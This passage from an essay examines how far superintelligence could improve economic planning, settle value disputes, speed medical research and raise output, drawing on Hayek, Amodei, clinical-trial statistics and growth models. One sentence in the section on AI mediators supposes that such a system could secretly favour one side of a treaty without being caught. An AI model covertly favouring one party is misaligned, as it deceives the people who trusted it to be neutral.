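Practical methods have also improved. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers sped this up about 1,000-fold and better algorithms about 43,000-fold. A superintelligence might well find more such improvements.

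Real economies are also harder to plan than linear programming assumes. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a plane however few passengers it carries, and no general method can quickly find the best plan when production involves such fixed costs. But markets don't find the best plan either, so a plan meant to replace a market only has to work better than the market. Shalizi's calculation doesn't rule that out. He says the difficulties are of scale rather than principle, and that planning already works for problems of limited scope.

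### What sensors and assistants could collect

Soviet planners struggled with their data long before they ran out of computing power. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% modelling. Managers also lied about what their factories could do. A manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's report has reason to report a capacity of 100 when the true figure is 120. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for this.

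In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both the computational and the informational objections to central planning. Scanners, sensors and transcripts turn local knowledge into data, and AI can process far more of it than the people in a head office can. Walmart's headquarters may now have more information about a shop's stock, and about its customers' taste in ice cream, than a shopkeeper in Hayek's time had.

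Their model compares a head office with the managers of, say, a chain of cafés. If a manager's knowledge can't leave her head, the chain does best when she owns her café, because she then gains most from learning what her neighbours like. If AI can record and transfer that knowledge, central ownership is certain to be better whenever:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of cafés, and K is the number head office can keep track of. λ is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when head office coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's ordinary value she could get without head office. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can track only 25 of them, coordination has to make her effort 4.8 times as valuable. If AI lets it track all 100, just over 1.2 times is enough.

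Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American shops. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent each branch instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. By 1991 Walmart's system was generating restocking orders for individual stores. Between 1977 and 2007 the share of retail sales made by single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third, though cheaper imports and larger stores could explain part of that.

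Walmart shows that a large firm can plan centrally, but not that a whole economy can be planned. It pays market prices for its lorries and land, and can judge its plans by its profits. Mises made the same point about the state-run enterprises of his day, which could make economic calculations only because they operated within a market.

AI could also move decisions away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that much of a chain's unwritten knowledge, such as how to market a product or run a supply chain, is held at headquarters. A café owner with a capable AI might no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of one organisation supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

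Whether sensors can answer Hayek's objection depends on what the planner needs to know. A half-empty ship is easy to detect, and port computers already do it. The unwritten skills of Zeiss's mirror-makers are harder to record, but cameras might capture some of them. Choices that people haven't yet had to make are the hardest to learn about. A baker may not know whether she would give up her Saturdays for a second oven until someone offers her one at a definite price. An AI assistant that knew her well could make a good guess, though predictions about individuals are often poor. She might also tell it to bargain for her rather than report honestly to the planners.

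A superintelligence could put a copy of itself in every bakery and port. Unlike the members of any human organisation, the copies might all share one goal and so have no reason to lie to one another. They would still have to rely on what people told them and decide which information was worth passing on.

### When people respond to the plan

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, described another limit on central control in the 1950s. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as in the disturbances it has to counter. Suppose a planning office can face 12 kinds of trouble and has only three orders to give. If each order has a different result for each kind of trouble, the office can't reduce the number of different results below 12/3 = 4, so it can't keep the result steady.

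Shalizi applies the law to dictators, who can't form real preferences about millions of goods and have to leave the details to officials. A superintelligence could have a separate response ready for every good, but it would also need the means to carry out each one. A central bank with a single interest rate can't cool the housing market in one city and revive it in another, however well it understands both. People also keep adding variety by inventing products, moving house and finding ways round the rules.

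Some of the ways people respond to a plan make the planner's measurements useless. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist and a fierce critic of the system, gives an example in his 1990 foreword to Mises's essay. Soviet planners set each factory's profit as a percentage of its costs. At a rate of 10%, a factory earned 10 roubles on a coat that cost 100 to make and 15 roubles on one that cost 150, so managers gained by wasting cloth. A better planner would have foreseen this, but thousands of managers with their own AI advisers would still look for the easiest way to score well on whichever measure it chose.

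Social scientists call it reflexivity when a forecast or plan changes the behaviour it describes. Intelligence helps a forecaster allow for this effect. Suppose an app forecasts the percentage of drivers who will take a bridge. Drivers avoid a bridge they expect to be full, so an announcement of x% leads 80 − 0.6x per cent to take it. If the app announces 80%, only 32% take the bridge, but if it announces 50%, exactly 50% do. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that some forecast will still come true after it is published whenever people's reactions change smoothly with the number announced. To find that forecast, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

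But no public forecast can be right about someone determined to do the opposite of what it predicts. A forecaster can avoid this by keeping the forecast secret. A planner can't do that as easily, because people can't follow a plan they haven't seen.

### Problems without an agreed goal

The formula for the perfect plan includes v, the value of each good, and someone has to choose those values. Shalizi argues that no computer can make this choice as a technical matter, because giving up some towels to get more nappies expresses a preference, and people's preferences differ. Even if citizens voted on the outline of a plan, the officials who filled in the details would still have to make such choices.

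In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, used the term "wicked problems" for policy problems of this kind. They contrasted these with "tame" problems such as a chess puzzle, where everyone can tell whether an answer is right. People can't agree on a final statement of a wicked problem, because each way of describing it favours a particular remedy. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Each attempt also changes the situation, so nobody can try another solution from the same starting point.

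An imaginary region has a small maternity unit in each of two towns. A superintelligence predicts that merging them in the larger town will save three babies a year, because specialists can then be on duty day and night. It also predicts that one more baby a year will die among families in remote villages, who will have an hour's drive to the unit. Everyone accepts both figures, but doctors say the problem is a shortage of specialists, while the villagers say it is bad roads and slow ambulances. The region can't try the merger for a year and then reverse it, because the midwives from the closed unit will have found other jobs.

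Perfect prediction doesn't tell the region whether it may save three babies by putting others at greater risk. A vote may not tell it either. Suppose the options are to keep both units, merge them in the larger town, or build a new one midway, and that three equal groups rank them like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers who oppose new buildings | Keep both | Merge | Build midway |
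| Residents of the larger town | Merge | Build midway | Keep both |
| Residents of the smaller town | Build midway | Keep both | Merge |

Two groups out of three prefer keeping both units to merging them, two prefer merging to building midway, and two prefer building midway to keeping both. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. A superintelligence couldn't find an option that beats every other in a majority vote, because none of these three does. It could still suggest a fourth option that most people liked better, such as a merger with a helicopter for the villages, if the region could afford it.

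Some philosophers think moral questions have correct answers. A mind with Bostrom's "general wisdom" might be better than we are at finding them, but the villagers would still have to be persuaded that its answers were correct.

### Missing knowledge and missing agreement in climate policy

Rittel and Webber's term "wicked problem" covers both problems that people don't know how to solve and problems on which they can't agree, and climate change is both. Engineers still lack cheap ways to make steel, cement and jet fuel without emissions. In 2021 the UN's climate panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would probably cause between 2.5 and 4°C of warming. More intelligence could help engineers find cheaper methods and scientists narrow that range.

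Governments have known for decades that taxing carbon reduces emissions. Yet voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, and France dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018. Part of the disagreement concerns what people today owe future generations. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government discounted future damage at about 1.4% a year, which makes $1,000 of damage a century from now worth about $250 today. At 4%, closer to what critics such as the economist William Nordhaus preferred, the same damage is worth about $20. Data on growth and interest rates can narrow this gap, but part of it is an ethical disagreement about how much weight to give future people.

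Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and should commit fully to building data centres for AI. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* objects that the main obstacle to meeting those goals is coordination. Many governments and firms would have to act against their short-term interests, and any solution would have to be affordable, quick and morally acceptable to everyone. The last condition is too strict, since governments often act without everyone's consent. The paper concedes that a superintelligence might find a cheap solution that is easy to carry out.

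The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres cause about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and that this could reach 500 million by 2035. An extra 320 million tonnes a year for ten years would roughly equal a month of the world's energy emissions. If AI had a one-in-ten chance of bringing the whole decline in emissions forward by a year, the average saving would be slightly larger than those extra emissions. So the bet could be reasonable on climate grounds alone, even for someone who doubts that superintelligence is near.

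The case is much weaker if governments treat AI as a reason to stop cutting emissions elsewhere. If that kept the world's emissions 10% higher for ten years, the extra would equal a full year of emissions. AI would then have to be certain to bring the decline forward by a year just to offset that, and the world would already have put off the hard decisions.

### Cheaper technology, better bargains and trusted mediators

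Optimists reply that people can settle a conflict without agreeing about values if technology reduces what they have to give up. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers could develop affordable substitutes, which helped a great deal because nobody had to give up refrigerators. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% between 2010 and 2020, and people who care little about the climate now install them to save money. Technology helps much less in disputes over things that only one side can have, such as a holy site or first place in the world.

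Better bargaining could settle other disputes, but a theorem limits what intelligence alone can achieve. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller of a house who each know only what it is worth to them, so each has a reason to bluff. If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a sale would benefit both half the time. Under the best possible rules, they trade only when the buyer values the house at least 25 more than the seller does. Such trades happen 28% of the time and achieve 84% of the possible gains. No mediator who has to rely on what the two choose to say can do better on average.

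A mediator who could check the facts would escape this limit. Two countries might let an AI inspect their secret military accounts and announce only whether a treaty was fair. Human inspectors can't do this as safely, because they remember what they saw. But both countries would have to trust whoever built and ran the AI, and a system clever enough to find fair terms could also favour one side without being caught.

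In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of a more modest AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", which helps small groups find common ground on questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. Each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The group sees and criticises the statement predicted to win the most support, and the language model then revises it.

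More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to ones written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. But the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals, so the experiments don't show that AI can outdo a skilled diplomat. Group members also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. The villagers and townspeople in the maternity dispute might sign one saying that every mother deserves safe care close to home, and still disagree about which unit to close.

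## How much faster could greater intelligence cure disease?

Hardly anyone objects to curing Alzheimer's disease, so medical research avoids most of the disagreements about goals that make climate policy so hard. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei makes the unusually specific prediction that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He expects that people will by then be able to prevent Alzheimer's, eliminate most cancer and perhaps live twice as long.

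### Amodei's five factors

Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Similarly, he expects five factors to limit what a world with plenty of intelligence could achieve.

- Speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and an experiment on them can't finish sooner.
- Need for data: particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
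- Intrinsic complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei rejects both the view that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He expects factors other than intelligence to hold AI back a lot at first, then less as it invents faster experiments and better instruments. Some delay would remain because researchers have to run experiments, learn from them and try again. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" about 100 years in one.

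Amodei has kept this forecast but now worries more about what it would bring. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he again expects a century of progress in a decade, and he lists rapid advances in biology among the risks. For example, an attempt to make people more intelligent might also make them less stable. Soon afterwards, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% sure of getting a "country of geniuses" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as making discoveries like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and his medical forecast depends heavily on discoveries of that kind.

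### A few discoveries behind most of the progress

Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck, although those researchers may also have the best laboratories. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AIs could work on them at once. He also thinks many could have been made years earlier.

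CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. Biologists noticed repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but it took until 2012 for Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues to show how to use the system behind them to cut DNA at a chosen point. A better mind could surely have saved some of those 25 years. But nobody could see an important clue, that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, until laboratories had sequenced enough viruses. The first CRISPR medicine, for sickle cell disease, took another 11 years to reach patients.

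### AlphaFold

The best evidence for Amodei's optimism is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its predictions of a protein's backbone were typically off by about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best team's were off by nearly three. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

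Protein folding suited AI unusually well. Laboratories had been adding measured structures to a public archive since 1971, and AlphaFold trained on about 170,000 of them. The goal was also clear, because a program can calculate how far each predicted atom is from its true position. The organisers of CASP, a structure-prediction contest, could check predictions quickly because they already had the measured structures. Medicine has no archive of comparable size that records what different drugs did inside the human body.

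Chemists also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will help a patient. They have known the shape of BACE1, an enzyme that helps produce the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, since 2000. The drug company Merck developed a drug that blocked it so well that amyloid in patients' spinal fluid fell by more than 60%. Merck stopped two large trials of the drug in 2017 and 2018. Patients who took it did no better than those on a placebo, and in one trial they did slightly worse. A perfect prediction of the enzyme's shape would not have prevented this failure, because Merck had misjudged the disease. Newer versions of AlphaFold also predict how a drug attaches to a protein, which helps chemists design the drug, but they still can't tell from this whether it will help patients.

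### From a molecule to a medicine

Researchers test a promising molecule first in animals and then in three phases of human trials. The table uses averages that the American trade group BIO and its partners calculated for 2011 to 2020, plus a rough figure for the years before human trials.

| Stage | Main purpose | Length in years | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | Find a molecule worth trying | About 5 | – |
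| Phase I | Check safety and dose in a few people | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase II | Look for signs that it works | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirm that it works in many patients | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review | Regulators decide | 1.3 | 91% |

Multiplying the four percentages shows that only about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach patients. Phase II is the hardest stage because it is often the first real test of whether the researchers understood the disease. Estimates of how long trials take vary with the method. OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting drug development as slow, gives an average of nearly 7.5 years, compared with 9.2 years in the table.

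Drug development also became much less productive after 1950. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. The decline has levelled off since about 2010, partly because companies have used genetic evidence to choose better targets.

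Research tools improved greatly during the same decades. McCarty reports in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Scannell and colleagues blamed the decline partly on stricter regulators and on the many effective older drugs that a new one has to beat. Their finding gives reason to doubt that faster discovery alone will produce more medicines. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, who expects AI to understand diseases better as well as work faster.

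### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If a part that takes up a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes 15 years, 5 for discovery and 10 for trials and review, so discovery takes one third of the time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1.43 times faster. If discovery becomes instant, the process is still only 1.5 times faster, because trials and review take the same 10 years. Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, has said that AI is already reducing discovery from years to months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. Even if that were true of every drug, most of the wait would remain.

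In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, which was unusually fast for a vaccine, and testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same, and a better understanding of disease could shorten it by preventing failures. Suppose doctors need three attempts to cure a disease, and each new attempt begins only after the last one has failed. The first two drugs each take 5 years of discovery and 6 years of trials before failing at the end of phase II.

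| What changes | Years until the cure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 + 11 + 15 = 37 |
| Discovery is instant | 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 |
| Discovery is instant and the first drug works | 10 |
| As above, and trials and review take 3 years | 3 |

The last row is about 12 times faster than the first, which is the sort of gain Amodei predicts. That gain requires better drug choices and much shorter trials as well as faster discovery. The example overstates today's delay, because companies often test rival ideas at the same time.

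Fewer failures would also produce more medicines. If half of all drugs entering human trials succeeded instead of 8%, the same number of drugs would yield about six times as many medicines. But hospitals would need to run far more phase III trials, because at least 50 of every 100 drugs would have to reach that phase, compared with about 15 now.

### AI-designed drugs so far

Early results suggest that AI helps more with designing molecules than with avoiding failure in patients. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trials of drugs that AI companies had discovered. In phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate, which suggests that AI is good at finding molecules the body tolerates. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few to rule out a real improvement.

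Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI suggested which protein to block and designed the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients that Insilico reported in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the protein to a molecule worth testing. By the time it published these results, human trials had taken about three and a half years and had not reached phase III.

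The Japanese company Takeda reported a stronger result in December 2025. Its psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, succeeded in two phase III trials, and about 30% of the patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. Chemists had found the molecule with the help of physics simulations and machine learning. But other researchers had already shown that blocking the same protein works against psoriasis, so the chemists used computers to improve the molecule and didn't have to solve the harder problem of which protein to target.

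Recursion, an American company, used AI to study images of diseased cells and identify an existing compound as a possible treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans after a year looked encouraging, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit, and Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025. Even with more computing, the company could not have learned this before the patients' second year.

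### Smaller trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The usual formula for trial size supports his argument. In a standard trial with two groups, each group needs roughly 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A drug with a d of 0.25 needs about 256 patients per group, while a drug with four times the benefit needs about 16.

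The CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease had an effect that large. Of the 31 patients doctors had followed long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe attack of pain. Regulators approved the treatment on that evidence, although it involves chemotherapy and permanently alters a patient's cells.

A strong benefit doesn't make rare harms any easier to find. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people for a 95% chance that it appears even once. Some harms also take years to appear. Doctors began prescribing the bone-strengthening drug alendronate in the 1990s, and about a decade passed before they recognised that long use of such drugs can occasionally cause the thigh bone to break. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept the risk of undiscovered harms and take a new drug early, but healthy people may not accept it for a pill they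 would take for decades to slow ageing. Amodei himself notes that even if someone doubled the human lifespan within ten years, nobody could yet be sure of it.

### Too hopeful about trials and institutions

In the interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that better drugs could cut clinical trials to about a year. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo points out that recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes time however good the drug is. Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that others in medicine also think Amodei's forecast goes too far.

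Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers can predict unusually well which drugs will work, because removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that of women after menopause. Almost 84% of phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two new drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are fairly rare, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. That costs $500 million to $1 billion, which few companies will pay.

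This is good evidence that better predictions alone don't guarantee investment, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei's argument. Suppose 2% of patients on existing osteoporosis drugs break a bone each year, and a new drug prevents every fracture. In a one-year trial with 500 people in each group, doctors would expect ten fractures on the old drugs and none on the new one, which is enough to show it works. Osteoporosis trials are very large partly because new drugs have been only somewhat better than old ones. Regulators might still want a longer study to look for harm.

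The length of trials also affects which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23%. If AI improved drugs but didn't shorten trials, companies would invest more in diseases whose treatments can be tested quickly than in slow ones such as ageing.

One remedy is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. In osteoporosis, doctors can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Regulators accepted this after a 12-year effort, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than a gap in the science. She also recommends copying Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a second review by the national regulator. People in the industry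 told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy delays trials, and he hopes AI will help reform them. He also points out that people usually adopt new medicines once they exist, unlike some other technologies. But officials and legislators would still have to accept even a perfect reform drafted by an AI, and they have been able to follow Australia's example for years.

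### At the laboratory bench

Much of the delay comes before any trial. McCarty argues that slow experiments and the complexity of cells are the main obstacles, and that scientists must reduce both before AI can show its full value in biology. Inserting a new piece of DNA into cells can take a week. Growing a billion cells from a single one takes 30 doublings, which is about ten hours for the bacterium *E. coli* and a month for human cells. Switching to a bacterium from an American salt marsh would cut the time to less than five hours, but researchers who want to know how human cells behave can't switch.

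Biologists also can't yet predict the results of simple experiments. Nobody knows whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene until someone tries it. When researchers deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. McCarty hopes for a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments, but building one would first require far more measurements of how real cells change over time.

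An AI that directs experiments from a computer may also miss what a person in the room would notice. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with the reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily film on a dish without being told to look for one.

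Amodei replies that critics picture AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people and robots, and invents new methods. Such an AI could order the missing measurements itself. With good enough sensors, it might also have suspected the gasket sooner.

There is little direct evidence on how much today's AI helps people with laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole series, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4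 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The trial tested beginners using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of what a newer model could do for an experienced scientist.

An AI's contribution to a discovery is also hard to measure. Suppose a company announces that its AI has found a new enzyme, and a university laboratory replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and had given the AI its unpublished results. The AI may still have made a useful connection, but it would have started from the laboratory's work. To know how much time the AI saved, we would have to know how soon the laboratory would have made the discovery without it.

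AI may help first with the diseases that already have the most data. Fidji Simo, a co-founder of the company ChronicleBio, expects rapid progress on cancer because decades of research have produced large collections of genetic data, scans and patient records. Webull's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* reports that she thinks nobody has collected the right data for many complex chronic diseases, and that this holds researchers back more than regulation does. Her company collects such data, so she has a stake in the claim.

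### Too timid about superintelligence

Other critics think Amodei expects too little. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, several readers object that he seems to imagine AI staying slightly above the best humans for a decade, when it could become far more intelligent. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei writes that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. In an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such problems than 100 million geniuses.

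One reader answers that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI could put far more thought into them than our whole civilisation has put into anything. Another suggests that robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, and notes that Amodei himself credits the greatest advances in biology to tools that overcame complexity and missing data. A superintelligence should be very good at inventing such tools.

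Researchers have already got round a bottleneck of this kind in testing HIV drugs. Early trials had to wait for patients to fall ill or die. In the 1990s researchers learned to measure the amount of virus in the blood, which showed within weeks whether a drug was working, so they no longer had to wait for the disease to run its course. In 1996 American regulators approved the HIV drug indinavir after a review of only 42 days, and deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by almost half the following year.

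The same approach has also killed people. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that made the heartbeat regular, assuming this would help patients survive. They learned of the mistake only when researchers counted deaths in a large trial and found that patients on two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

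A reader of Teslo's article on the Asimov Press website proposes a more radical way to avoid the delay of trials. A superintelligence might test drugs in accurate simulations or on organs grown from a patient's own cells, a hundred times faster than in a trial and with 99% certainty that the results would hold in people. That would remove most of the delay if doctors could trust the 99%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one drug in 100 would fail, they would need to see about 300 drugs in a row work in people as the simulation predicted. American regulators approve only about 50 new drugs a year. The simulation's makers could check it against thousands of trials that have already been run, but an AI that had read the results might have fitted its simulation to them. Building a record of correct predictions could take only a few years for drugs against short infections, but it would take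 decades for drugs against ageing.

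## How much does intelligence add to output when physical inputs are scarce?

A superintelligence that designed a safe cure in an afternoon would still need factories to make it and nurses to give it to patients. Most production combines thought with physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that extra intelligence therefore adds less and less to output if physical inputs stay fixed. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* illustrates this with a baseball batter. A better brain would predict each ball's path more accurately, but some balls would still be out of reach and others too fast for any arm to hit.

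### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into two sectors. The physical sector covers work that someone has to do in person, including surgery and classroom teaching. The intelligence sector covers everything people could do remotely. Total output is:

Y = (a × P^r + (1 − a) × I^r)^(1/r)

Y is total output, P is the output of the physical sector, and I is the output of the intelligence sector. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the physical sector matters. The exponent r, which is always below 1, sets how easily one sector's output can replace the other's. If r is negative, the two outputs are complements, like a cook and a recipe. If r is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, like business trips and video calls.

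Suppose P = 1 and a = 0.5, so that output is 1 when I = 1. If r = −1, output is 2I/(I + 1). Raising I from 1 to 10 raises output to 20/11, or about 1.8, and output stays below 2 however large I gets. If r = 0.5, raising I to 100 raises output to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30, and output keeps growing without limit as I increases.

| r | Output when I = 10 | Output when I = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
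| −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.67 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | None |

The dispute over how far intelligence could raise output is therefore largely about r. A negative r guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. In their main simulation, Kording and Marinescu use r = −0.67 and an illustrative a = 0.2. Starting from P = I = 1, those values put the ceiling at about 11 times today's output, enough to make the average person in the world richer than the average Swiss is now. So someone could accept their whole argument and still expect AI to transform the economy.

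### The evidence for r

Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has measured r directly. They take their value of −0.67 from research that estimates how readily American manufacturers replace workers with machines. When wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, manufacturers increase the number of machines per worker by about 6%. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, and since the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), r is −0.67.

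To use this figure, Kording and Marinescu have to treat machines as the physical input and workers as the intelligence. This is a loose analogy, since much factory work is physical. The research also measured how firms respond to modest changes in cost, and they might respond very differently if intelligence became a million times cheaper.

There is also indirect evidence, including the plateau in cognitive ability among top earners. Computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although chips were improving far faster. In late 2024, generative AI was saving American workers only about 1.4% of their working time on average. A negative r would explain these results, but so could slow adoption. The AI figure also predates the agents that now write whole programs.

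### When the physical sector can grow

The main reply to Kording and Marinescu is that the physical sector would not stay fixed. A superintelligence could design better robots, which could build factories that make more robots. The formula allows for this, because doubling both P and I doubles output whatever the value of r. With r = −1 and unlimited intelligence, output in the example is 2P. If robots could double the physical sector every year, output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, even though extra intelligence on its own would add nothing.

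Better designs can also get more out of the same physical inputs. An LED bulb uses about 9 watts to give as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb. Kording and Marinescu leave this kind of gain out of their model by holding the productivity of physical inputs constant.

They answer that robots improve much more slowly than AI. By their figures, the price of an industrial robot fell roughly 5% a year, from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. But past robot prices may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could design.

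Their second answer is that the model still works if robots take over much of the physical sector. They would redraw the boundary, putting work that machines can't do profitably in a "human domain" and everything else in a "machine domain". This changes the claim a good deal, because the scarce input is now human labour. The claim also depends on some essential work remaining for people. Kording and Marinescu think it will, because complex robots are expensive and governments may restrict them.

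Nobody knows how quickly a robot-run economy could copy itself. The stock of machines and buildings that American businesses use has grown by about 3.4% a year since 1987, a rate that doubles it about every 21 years. Robots could work around the clock and wouldn't have to wait for more electricians to finish training, but they would still need ore, electricity and land, and mines and power stations take years to build.

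### Weak links

Growth economists apply the same reasoning to individual tasks. If tasks are complements, the ones that improve least limit the whole economy, much as the slow step does in Amdahl's law. Michael Kremer named his 1993 version after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Stanford economist Charles Jones wrote about "weak links" in 2011 and has since applied the idea to AI.

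Suppose r = −1 in the formula and AI does some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If those tasks used to account for 5% of all costs, output rises by only about 5% (1/0.95). If they accounted for half, output doubles, and if they accounted for 95%, it rises 20-fold. Automation could therefore add little to output for years and then raise it enormously once few weak links remain.

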